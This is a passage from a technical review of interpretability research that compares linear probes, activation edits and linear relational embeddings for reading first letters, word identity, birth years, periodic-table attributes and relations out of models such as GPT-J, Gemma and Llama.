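Kaushal and Mahowald's probes were nonlinear, so they don't show whether a weighted sum would be enough. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Watkins and Bloom repeated the test on GPT-J with linear probes and got F1 scores close to those of the nonlinear ones. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Watkins and Bloom scored their probes on all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, including those used in training, which inflates their scores, but their test set was not balanced, which usually lowers F1 for rare letters. The linear probes scored higher than the nonlinear ones on J, X, Q and Z, which Watkins and Bloom suspect is a sign of overfitting.

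Watkins and Bloom then trained 26 linear probes to recognise a token's first letter. Each probe's weights form a direction in the space of starting vectors. To predict a first letter, they chose the letter whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to the token's vector, meaning it pointed most nearly the same way. This gave the right letter for 98.7% of tokens, whereas always answering "S", the most common first letter, would be right for only 9%. They also report that probes for second and third letters worked "with varying degrees of success", but give no scores.

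When Watkins and Bloom prompted GPT-J for the first letter, it answered correctly for 96.7% of tokens. To find out whether the model relies on the probe directions, they removed some of the right letter's direction from each starting vector and asked again. For a vector *e* and a probe direction *w*, the altered vector is

$$e' = e - k\,\frac{e \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

At *k* = 1, the vector has no component along the probe direction. At *k* = 2, the component is as large as it was originally but points away from the letter.

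| *k* | GPT-J's answer correct | Closest probe direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged) | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 94.5% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 2.5% |

Removing the direction entirely therefore made almost no difference to GPT-J's answers. This is partly because many vectors point slightly away from the other 25 letters, so the right letter is still the closest when its similarity is zero. But GPT-J also withstood larger changes that made the probe method fail, so the paper concludes that the model must also use other information.

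The opposite intervention, adding the direction of a random letter, worked better. It made GPT-J name that letter in 94% of 300 trials, and in 98% after a correction for the different lengths of the probe vectors. The change was often specific to spelling. With *k* = 2, GPT-J no longer gave "h" as the first letter of "hatred", but it still defined the word correctly, even at *k* = 10. Larger changes damaged the definitions too. This is much broader causal evidence than Gurnee and Tegmark's single neuron for dates. It shows that the first-letter directions affect the model's answers but are not their only source.

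When Watkins and Bloom asked GPT-J whether a word contained a given letter, it answered "yes" almost every time, and its accuracy was little better than chance. Yet a linear probe can recover the answer from the starting vector, and GPT-J can often spell the word out one letter at a time. A high probe score for a property therefore doesn't mean that the model can correctly answer a question about that property in a single step.

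### First letters in later layers

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained first-letter probes throughout the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, rather than only on the starting vectors (layer 0). Each prompt gave a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word. They used only words that are a single token. They read the activation at the new word's token, trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the other 20%.

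The paper plots the probes' F1 by layer without stating the values, but it compares the probes with sparse autoencoders, its main subject. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation from a small number of reusable directions. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues compared the linear probe with the autoencoder direction most similar to it. On average, the probes did better than the directions from every autoencoder they tried on this model. At layer 3, for example, one autoencoder direction responded to most words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not to "short", which the probe could classify. First letters can therefore be read linearly beyond layer 0, even where a method without labels fails to isolate them cleanly.

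The case of "short" also provides some causal evidence. The autoencoder had a separate direction for the word "short", and switching it off strongly reduced Gemma's preference for the answer S. When the researchers first removed the part of that direction lying along the S probe, switching it off had almost no effect. The test covered only one word in one layer, but it shows that the probe had found something the model was using. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still uses first-letter probe directions, in GPT-2, as the standard for judging new autoencoders.

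Chanin and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation and measures the effect on the model's answer. Changing the activation at the word's token changed the answer up to about layer 17. From about layer 18, it had little effect, because attention had already copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

The first letter must therefore still be present at the word's token about two thirds of the way through the model for attention to copy it to later tokens. It may remain there afterwards, because attention adds information to later tokens without erasing it from earlier ones. A probe at the word's token might therefore succeed at layer 20, even though changing the activation there is too late to affect the output.

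This result may not apply to names. The examples in the prompt establish that the task is spelling before the model reaches the new word, which may make the model more likely to keep the letter available, and a bare list of names has no such examples. Every word was also a single token, so the experiment couldn't test whether information about the first letter of a longer name reaches its last token.

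### How surface form changes through the layers

Two studies follow the identity of whole words or tokens through a wider range of models. They show how much of the text's surface form remains readable in the middle layers, though they don't measure letters directly.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes to predict a word's lemma, its dictionary form, so that "walk" and "walked" have the same label. If a word had several tokens, they used the last one. Linear probes had an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the earliest layers. Accuracy declined towards the last layers, but by very different amounts. In DeBERTa-v3-Large it fell from 0.9 to 0.3, while in Pythia-6.9B it fell much less. For Turkish words, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

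Nonlinear probes lost less accuracy in the deeper layers. Li and Subramani measure the difference with a "linear separability gap":

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{nonlinear}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{linear}}$$

A positive gap means the information is still there, but a weighted sum can't fully extract it. Li and Subramani conclude that models store word identity linearly in the early layers and increasingly nonlinearly later on. Part of the decline may come from the probes, since the linear ones used the same penalty, λ = 0.01, at every layer instead of one chosen for each layer.

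Linear probes for inflection, such as tense and number, by contrast kept an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 through all layers in most languages. In English, the end of a word often shows its inflection, as in "walked" and "dogs". A probe for last letters could therefore still score fairly well in the middle layers by using grammatical information, which would not help a probe for first letters. This is a reason not to treat first-letter and last-letter relations as interchangeable tests of spelling.

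Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to identify the exact input token from its activation, out of the entire vocabulary. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to produce embeddings for search and similar tasks. Token identity was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle of the model. It became somewhat easier to read in later layers, then harder again near the end. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't include a table of accuracies.

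Rizwan and colleagues found little sign that the middle layers replace spelling with meaning. On several tests of meaning, including classification and retrieval, the activations also did worse in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. They place this dip at 40 to 60% of the model's depth, which is within the range where probes for latitude do well. The two results are compatible because the tests of meaning used whole sentences rather than single facts about a name.

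In both studies, word identity is most readable early and less readable in the middle. Li and Subramani report that it keeps declining after that, but the other study does not. The probes' different targets could explain this, since a lemma probe must treat "walk" and "walked" as the same, while a token probe must tell them apart. The models, texts and probe designs also differ, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

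Neither pattern necessarily holds for letters, because a token probe's wrong answer can have the right first letter ("dig" for "dog") or the wrong one ("puppy" for "dog"). Choosing among 26 letters is also much easier than choosing among all the tokens in a vocabulary, so letter probes could work well in layers where token probes do poorly.

### Lost, stored differently or at another token?

Suppose a linear probe reads the last token of each name at a middle layer and predicts their first letters poorly. The letter may be missing from the model's activations at that layer, present in a form a linear probe can't read, or present at another token.

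For names of several tokens, the most likely cause of poor recovery is probing the wrong token. The last token's representation initially has no information about the name's first letter, and in Gemma-2-2B that information stayed at the word's own token until the model needed it at another position. This explanation is an inference from how tokenisation and attention work. Kaushal and Mahowald, Watkins and Bloom, and Chanin and colleagues all probed single tokens, so none of them tested it.

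For single-token words, the model is unlikely to lose letter information completely, at least in a spelling prompt, because Gemma-2-2B could still use the first letter at layer 17. It is more plausible that the model encodes the letters differently. Li and Subramani's nonlinear probes recovered some of the word identity that their linear probes missed, and the same may be true of letters.

One could separate these three explanations by training linear and nonlinear probes for the first letter on names of two or more tokens, at every layer and at both the first and last tokens. If the linear probe succeeds at the first token and both probes fail at the last, the problem is token position. If the nonlinear probe succeeds at the last token but the linear one fails there, the problem is format. If both fail at both tokens, the letter may be lost, or the probes may be too weak or have too little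 data.

Patching could settle that last case. The researcher would prompt the model for a name's first letter and, at a middle layer, replace the activation at the name's first token with one from a name that begins with a different letter. If the answer changes to the new letter, the information was there and the probes missed it. The patch has to be made before attention copies the letter to later tokens, which in Gemma-2-2B happens at about layer 18. After that, an unchanged answer would not show what the token still contains.

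Names that share a first token should all go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe could learn that "Piet" goes with P without needing a general representation of the letter. The last token can also provide indirect clues to the first letter, because surname endings and common initials both vary by language. A fair baseline would therefore be a probe that predicts the first letter from the last token's starting vector alone. Only a score above that baseline would show that the layers had brought the first letter, or further clues to it, to the end of the name.

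## Do attributes with a natural order, such as atomic number, fit better?

Many ordered attributes fit well, but having a natural order doesn't guarantee a good fit. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, applied one method to several numerical properties in Llama-2-13B and got an R² of 0.91 for people's birth years but only 0.43 for the elevation of places, although both are clearly ordered. It is harder to tell whether ordered attributes fit better than unordered ones, because researchers usually use a different kind of probe for each and score it on a different scale.

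For atomic number, population or birth year, the probe is a single weighted sum of the activations. It works if the activations shift steadily in one direction as the value rises.

An unordered attribute, such as an object's material, has no natural numeric scale. A researcher could number the materials (wood 1, glass 2, steel 3) and fit a regression, but this would arbitrarily place glass between wood and steel. Researchers usually use a linear classifier instead, because it doesn't need the categories to be ordered.

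Months have an order, but it is cyclic. Numbering them from 1 to 12 puts December and January at opposite ends, even though they are neighbours. Suppose a model places the months evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and the probe has only those two dimensions to work with. The best weighted sum for the month's number then predicts 5.5 for January and 7.5 for December, and its R² is 0.63. The fault lies in the target, because two weighted sums can recover every month exactly if they predict the position on the circle instead of the number *m*:

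$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

This is still a linear probe. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the months differ in ways besides their positions on the circle. A probe for the month's number could therefore score above 0.63, but only by using those other differences.

### Birth years, populations and elevations

Heinzerling and Inui chose six common properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and gave the model a question such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" They read the activation at the last token of the name, at a layer 30% of the way through the model.

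Their regression predicted the number in the model's answer. If Llama-2-13B gets a birth year wrong, the wrong year is the label. The R² therefore measures how well the activation predicts the model's answer, and wrong answers don't necessarily lower it. This makes the scores hard to compare with Gurnee and Tegmark's for years of death, which use the true dates.

The method was partial least squares (PLS) regression. Ridge regression can use all 5,120 numbers in the activation freely, whereas PLS looks for a small number *k* of directions along which the activations vary together with the answers:

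$$Y \approx XWC^T$$

Here *X* holds the activations, *W* defines the *k* directions and *C* sets how much each one contributes. A researcher can estimate how many directions the attribute needs by raising *k* until R² stops improving.

Reaching the 0.91 for birth year took seven directions. Every property except elevation reached at least 0.79. Across the models tested, two to six directions were generally enough for 95% of the best R², and two or three for 80%. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the activations vary most and ignores the answers, needed 50 to 100. Shuffled answers and random activations produced no useful directions. The information is therefore concentrated in a tiny part of the activation, but one direction wasn't enough even for birth year, which is a single number.

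The paper does not explain the low score on elevation. The model may be partly guessing, in which case its answers would depend little on what it has stored about the place. The wording may also matter, since "How high is Sondrio?" is an odd way to ask about a town. Longitude fits well even though it is cyclic, with a jump from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. Few well-known places lie near that line, so the jump has little effect on a regression.

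### What happens when researchers edit these directions

To test whether the model uses the directions, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of a single direction to the activations around the name in five neighbouring layers. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number in the model's answer. The correlation is 1 if a larger edit always gives a larger number.

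| Property | R² | Effect of editing, averaged over 100 new entities |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | at least 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | at least 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation has the worst fit but responds most strongly to editing, while longitude fits well and responds weakly. The R² values don't support Heinzerling and Inui's inference, from the weak responses, that the model represents longitude and population less well. How well a probe can read an attribute seems to be separate from how easily one direction controls it.

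Editing along a direction can also have uneven effects. The model correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. Along the direction most closely tied to birth year, the strongest positive edit changed the answer to 1941 and the strongest negative one to 1815, but some weaker negative edits gave 1619. Edits along the fifth direction had a smoother effect, with answers from 1880 to 2012 and no reversals. For the population of Zittau, a small German town, the unedited answer was 40,000. Small positive edits raised it to 10 million and then 1.3 billion, and larger ones to 7.5 billion, so the answer rose with the edit but far from linearly. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model jumps to figures that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

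The edits also changed answers about other properties. In Llama-2-13B, the average effect was 0.85 on the intended property and 0.58 on the others. In Llama-2-7B, the two were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because someone born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui also suggest that the smaller model has general directions for small and large numbers, and that the context determines whether these become years, metres or inhabitants. If so, a direction fitted to population is less specific to population than its R² implies.

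### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for attributes that a model can't represent along separate lines. They call a feature with two or more dimensions "reducible" if some rotation and shift splits it into parts *a* and *b* that meet one of two conditions. Under the first condition, the parts are statistically independent:

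$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Their example is latitude and longitude, which a researcher can treat as two separate numbers. The other condition is that the parts are never active together, as with dog breeds if each breed has its own direction. A circle meets neither condition, because its two coordinates are usually both active and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features without specifying in advance which ones to find. They grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral-7B.

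A single direction doesn't capture the circular order of the days. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, projecting them onto a line from the centre through Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, and does the same for Wednesday and Saturday. Adding a second direction at right angles separates all seven. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a plane within the activation space. The circles are therefore evidence against the idea that every attribute is a line, but not against linear probes with two outputs.

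A circle in a plot doesn't prove that the model treats an attribute as cyclic, because the years of the twentieth century also form a circle even though they don't wrap around. Engels and colleagues have stronger evidence that models treat days and months as cyclic. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B use the circles in calendar sums that wrap around, such as finding the day two days after Saturday, and interventions on the circles support this.

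They also report that the circles represent time as continuous, so that positions between two days have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses 6,720 sentences that express varying degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the days form a continuous ring, shifting the emphasis from Monday to Tuesday should move the activation along it. The dispute matters less for probing than for understanding what lies between the days, since a linear classifier can separate seven days as easily at the ends of spokes as on a ring.

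### The periodic table

Chemical elements have several kinds of attribute. Atomic number, the number of protons, increases by one from each element to the next. Period and group are an element's row and column in the periodic table, so both are numbers that also work as categories. An element's category, such as metal or non-metal, has no numerical scale.

In *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, Lei and Cooper (2025) probed Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on the first 50 elements. They left out heavier elements because the 7B model sometimes got facts about them wrong. They put each element and attribute into 11 templates that stop just before the answer, such as "The atomic number of Al is", and read the activation at the last token. They used linear support vector regression, which ignores small errors, for numbers and a linear support vector classifier for categories.

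For numerical attributes, R² was high in the middle layers, sometimes higher than in the final layers. The main text plots R² by layer but doesn't state the values. R² couldn't be expected to reach 1 even at the end of the model. In a preprint of the study, *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Lei and Cooper estimated the final-layer vectors that would produce the numbers 1 to 50 as output, and a linear regression recovered the numbers from these vectors with an R² of 0.98.

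The classifiers' results for the same layers were weaker. Accuracy for period rose from about 0.7 in the middle layers to nearly 1 at the end, and accuracy for group rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Always choosing the largest class would score 0.36 for period and 0.10 for group. Most of the errors in the 70B model's middle layer were near misses, which lower R² only slightly but count as full errors in accuracy. Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers hold continuous values and the later ones sharpen the boundaries between them. The later layers also prepare the model to output a number, which makes the exact value easier to classify.

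For clear-cut categories such as metal and non-metal, the middle layers did as well as the final ones or better. With the same kind of probe, the middle layers therefore did better relative to the final ones on this unordered attribute than on two ordered ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of order, because separating metals from non-metals is much easier than choosing among 18 groups.

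### Did the probe have to place new elements?

Fifty elements in 11 prompt templates give 550 activations per attribute. Lei and Cooper used five-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth, with a different fifth held out each time. They don't say in the article whether all the prompts for an element stayed in the same fold, so it's unclear whether the R² measures how well the probe predicts attributes of elements it wasn't trained on.

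If the prompts were split into folds at random, a test prompt about aluminium would have about eight other aluminium prompts in the training set. Lei and Cooper's plots show the 11 prompts for each element forming a tight cluster in the middle layers. A probe could learn where the aluminium cluster is and assign it the number 13, and it could do this equally well if the atomic numbers were shuffled among the elements. A high R² would then show only that the model represents each element similarly in different sentences, not that it represents the order of the elements.

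If all 11 aluminium prompts were in the test fold, the probe would have to predict aluminium's atomic number after training only on other elements, such as magnesium and silicon. A high R² would then be evidence of order.

The classification results suggest that the folds did keep the training and test elements separate. A probe trained on aluminium's cluster should have little trouble assigning it to group 13, yet accuracy for group was only about 0.6 in the middle layers. In Llama-2-7B it was below 0.4, compared with more than 0.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Lei and Cooper attribute this difference to the older model's splitting "12" into "1" and "2", which can make 12 look like 1. The splitting should also matter less to a probe that could recognise the element. This evidence is indirect, because a strong penalty on the weights could lower accuracy too. A better check would give each element one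 random number, keep it for all 11 prompts and test whether the probe still succeeds. The article's plot of R² includes a random baseline, but the main text doesn't explain how Lei and Cooper constructed it.

### Attributes the prompt doesn't mention

Lei and Cooper also tried to read one attribute from prompts about another, for example an element's group from "The atomic number of Al is". They compared the results with those from prompts about the group, and with those from the activation at the element's token before any attribute appeared in the prompt. They avoided pairs of attributes with a direct linear relationship.

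Around halfway through the models, prompts about the wrong attribute gave a higher R² than the element's token alone. After about 60% of the depth, prompts about the right attribute gave the highest R², followed by the element's token alone and then prompts about the wrong attribute. The gap between the two kinds of prompt then widened with depth in 14 of 15 combinations of model and attribute. Lei and Cooper describe this as indirect recall that peaks in the middle layers, after which the model narrows down to the attribute the prompt is about.

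This result has the same problem with the split between training and test data, since a probe that recognises aluminium can supply any of its attributes. Lei and Cooper avoided the problem in another experiment, in which they fitted a linear map from the activations for one attribute to those for another. They used one template, so each element appeared only once and every test element was new. The fit again peaked in the middle layers of the 70B model, apart from high scores in the first layers, which they explain by shared wording.

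### Is there a spiral?

Lei and Cooper's most striking claim is that Llama-3.1-70B arranges the elements in a three-dimensional spiral. The test leaves out one element completely. They reduced the activations of the other 49 to 30 dimensions with PCA and fitted a linear map *W* from these to a chosen shape, such as a line or a spiral. They then worked backwards from the missing element's position on the shape, *f*₀, to an activation for it:

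$$\hat{h}_0 = P^{-1}\left(\bar{h} + W^{+}(f_0 - z)\right)$$

Here *h̄* is the average of the 49 reduced activations, *z* is where that average falls on the map, *W*⁺ reverses the map as far as possible, and *P*⁻¹ undoes the PCA. They inserted the result at layer 20 of 80, in a prompt ending "the atomic number of element", and checked which number the model produced.

The preprint gives results for ten set-ups, seven of which appear below. In the coordinates, *r* is the atomic number, *g* is the group, *p* is the period, and the angle is θ = 2π*g*/18.

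| Shape | Coordinates | Answers within 2 of the right number | R² of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | *r* | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid | *r*, *g*, *p* | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral | cos θ, sin θ, *r* | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening spiral | *r* cos θ, *r* sin θ, *r* | 72% | 0.82 |
| Widening circles stacked by period | *r* cos θ, *r* sin θ, *p* | 62% | 0.67 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | cos θ, sin θ, *r* | 20% | 0.64 |
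| Widening spiral, ordinary numbers instead of elements | *r* cos θ, *r* sin θ, *r* | 48% | −0.49 |

The spirals give a larger share of close answers, but the straight line has a higher R². Lei and Cooper prefer the share of close answers because the model's vectors for numbers reflect numerical distance reliably only over short gaps. The line is also at a disadvantage because it specifies each element with one coordinate instead of three. The grid is a fairer comparison, and both spirals clearly outperform it.

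The angle probably explains why, because it puts groups 18 and 1 side by side. Neon is in group 18, and the next element, sodium, is in group 1. The grid puts these groups at opposite ends of an axis, just as numbering the months 1 to 12 separates December from January. Shuffling the angles cut the share of close answers from 70% to 20%, so the result depends on the angles matching the true groups.

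The exact shape is less certain. The widening spiral beat the stacked circles by five elements out of 50, and it also produced close answers for 48% of ordinary numbers in prompts that didn't mention chemistry. The results suggest that a layer encodes both an element's atomic number and its position in the cycle of groups, which a probe for atomic number alone would miss.

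## How do attributes compare when one method is applied to all of them?

The studies so far used different models, metrics and probes, so their results for colour, spelling and location are hard to compare. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) applies one method to 47 relations. A relation links subjects to answers, such as fruits to their colours, words to their first letters, or landmarks to their countries. The paper's most detailed results are for GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Watkins and Bloom tested on first letters.

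Hernandez and colleagues replace everything the model does between subject and answer with a single linear map, then check whether the map gives the same answers as the model. They call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE), a term from Paccanaro and Hinton, who around 2000 proposed representing relations as linear maps.

### A linear map from the model's own derivatives

Suppose the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" at some layer, and let *o* be the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces "trumpet". The attention and MLP steps in between compute *o* = *F*(*s*, *c*), where *F* is a complicated function and *c* is the rest of the prompt.

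A smooth function is nearly straight over short distances. Its slope at a point is the Jacobian *J*, a table of how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. In GPT-J, *J* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Around Miles Davis's activation *s*₀, the first-order approximation is

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0, c) - Js_0\big)$$

The right-hand side has the form *Ws* + *b*, a table of weights times the activation plus a constant. If the model computes people's instruments almost linearly, a map derived from the activation for Miles Davis should also give the right instrument for the guitarist Cat Stevens.

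The slope at a single subject can be unrepresentative, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

For each of the eight, they put the other seven in the prompt with their answers, so the model could tell what kind of answer to give. Eight was the most that would fit in their graphics card's memory, but for most relations the results levelled off after about five.

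This average map changes too little from one subject to the next. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as *W* predicted. They trace the problem to layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the model. Their remedy is to multiply the slope by a constant β:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

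The value of β was 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. Averaged over all relations, the map agreed with the model for 0.43 of subjects at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 2.25. At β = 0 the map ignores the subject and gives the same answer every time, yet the average was still 0.17, so a map can score about 0.2 without using the subject.

### How an LRE differs from a trained probe

An LRE's weights come from the model's own derivatives instead of being fitted to labelled examples like a probe's. The researcher chooses only β and the layer, which removes the worry that a probe with many weights has learned the task by itself.

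The standard of success is also different. The model's own decoder turns the LRE's output into a token from the whole vocabulary, and faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this token matches the model's top prediction:

$$\arg\max_t D(\text{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s, c))_t$$

where *D* is the decoder and *t* runs over the vocabulary. If GPT-J believed that Miles Davis played the guitar, a faithful LRE would have to answer "guitar". But such errors don't enter the main results, because Hernandez and colleagues kept only the subjects that GPT-J answered correctly. Faithfulness here describes the facts the model knows, and a relation can score well even if the model knows few of them.

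Only the first token of each answer is scored. This works for colours and letters, which all have different first tokens in the dataset, but the 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens because many of their names start with "University". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE can match these answers without distinguishing one university from another.

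### Which relations fit?

Hernandez and colleagues sorted the relations into four groups. The last column averages their published scores for GPT-J.

| Group | Relations | Examples | GPT-J correct | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (a country's capital, a company's CEO) | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 0.48 |
| Commonsense (a fruit's colour, a tool's task) | 8 | 374 | 219 | 0.64 |
| Linguistic (a verb's past tense, a word's first letter) | 6 | 806 | 507 | 0.78 |
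| Bias (the gender associated with an occupation) | 7 | 213 | 96 | 0.83 |

One of the bias relations has no score because GPT-J got too few answers right on it. Of the other 46 relations, 22 (48%) scored above 0.6, and Hernandez and colleagues describe these as well approximated. The best scores, both 0.98, were for the comparative forms of adjectives and the gender associated with occupations. The worst were for company CEOs (0.06), people's fathers (0.07) and mothers (0.14), and the evolved forms of Pokémon (0.15).

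GPT-J names the right CEO for 69 companies according to the paper's main text, or about 90 according to its table of counts, so the CEO result is not due to a lack of knowledge. No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answer for more than 6% of these companies. They conclude that GPT-J finds CEOs in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

LREs did better in every group than the other methods, which included decoding the subject's activation directly, adding a constant vector to it, and applying a linear regression trained on eight examples. The comparison is rather unfair to regression, which has to estimate 4,096 weights for each output number from eight pairs of activations. A Jacobian contains far more information per example, because it describes how the output responds to each of the 4,096 input numbers. LREs computed from the subject's starting vector also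 did poorly, so processing in the layers matters for these relations overall.

The ranking of relations is fairly stable across models. The rank correlation of the scores was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, and 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B. Rohweder and colleagues found almost the same extremes in OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, compared with 88% and 7% in GPT-J. They scored every subject, including those for which the model answered wrongly, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.

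Hernandez and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt for four relations, and it made little difference. For capitals, the score stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four templates. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used a different probe to test properties of whole texts, such as their language and tense. According to Rohweder and colleagues' summary of its results, linearity varied with wording, model and layer.

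### Colour, letters and landmarks

The table shows the relations closest to the attributes in earlier sections, with capitals and CEOs for comparison. Chance is the score from guessing at random among the possible answers. The last column gives the share of the gap between chance and a perfect score that the LRE covers. This is Garg's calculation for places, with chance as the floor.

| Relation | Examples | GPT-J correct | Possible answers | Chance | Faithfulness | Share of gap |
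|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit's outside colour | 30 | 11.7 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 36 | 10.2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Word's first letter | 241 | 223.9 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Word's last letter | 241 | 28.2 | 18 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Landmark's country | 836 | 565.2 | 91 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Landmark's continent | 947 | 797.5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
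| Country's capital | 24 | 16.0 | 24 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Company's CEO | 298 | 90.2 | 287 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The counts of correct answers are averages over 24 random draws of the eight examples. They apparently exclude those eight, because GPT-J never got more than 16 of the 24 capitals or 233 of the 241 letters, each eight short of the total. If so, it gave the right outside colour for roughly half of the remaining fruits and the right inside colour for roughly a third.

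The scores again vary more within geography than between geography and everything else, so they do not support the idea that geographic attributes fit best. Both fruit colours score higher than a landmark's country or continent. Both letters do too, though their lead over continent is small. Other geographic relations score very high, such as capitals and a country's largest city (0.92).

The fruit scores are based on only 10 to 12 fruits per draw, so a single fruit changes them by about 0.1. The dataset also lists only one colour per fruit, so a fruit listed as red is dropped if GPT-J outputs "green", even though that answer may be reasonable. The remaining fruits are probably those with the most obvious colours.

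First and last letters have nearly the same faithfulness, but GPT-J gets 96% of first letters right and only 12% of last letters. The last-letter score therefore covers only the 28 or so words that GPT-J got right. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the LRE both produce the same default answer. If GPT-J often answers with one letter, many of its correct answers will be words that end in that letter, and the LRE can match them without using any information about spelling. The published scores don't rule this out.

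Watkins and Bloom's trained linear probes found the right first letter for 98.7% of GPT-J's tokens, using only the starting vectors. On the same model, the LRE for first letters matched the model on 58% of words at layer 7. The two tests used different collections of words, and Watkins and Bloom scored their probes on tokens they had also trained on, but these differences alone can't explain a gap of 40 points. An LRE can therefore miss much of what a trained linear probe can read.

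The scores also come from early layers of the model. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer where edits worked best. For the colours, letters and landmarks, these were layers 4 to 7 of GPT-J's 28. The table therefore doesn't show how well colour or spelling would score in the middle layers, where probes for latitude score highest.

### Changing the answer by editing the subject

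A faithful LRE might only imitate the model without resembling the way it reaches its answers. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by running the map backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the last-layer activation *o′* that the model produces for Cat Stevens and calculated what change to Miles Davis's activation would lead there:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

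Here *W*† is an approximate inverse of *W* that keeps only its 17 to 243 strongest directions, depending on the relation. A full inverse would magnify the noise in the weak ones. The edit adds Δ*s* to the activation at "Davis", and the model then completes the prompt. The edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the top prediction, and the share of edits that succeed is called causality.

Causality averaged 0.81 over all relations, compared with 0.59 for faithfulness. Causality was 0.83 for the outside colour of fruit, 0.93 for the inside colour, 0.91 for first letters, 0.83 for last letters, 0.68 for a landmark's country and 0.91 for its continent. Even for CEOs, 31% of the edits worked. Causality and faithfulness were strongly correlated across relations (0.84), so an LRE can usually edit the relations it approximates well.

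This is causal evidence on a much larger scale than most of the probing studies offer, but it doesn't show that GPT-J stores colour separately from a fruit's other attributes. The target activation comes from a real second subject, and Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited activation as an approximation of that subject's. An edit that turned Miles Davis into Cat Stevens in every respect would pass this test because, unlike RAVEL, it doesn't check that other attributes stay the same. The maps may also not be specific to their relations. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reports that they extract coarse properties that recur across relations.

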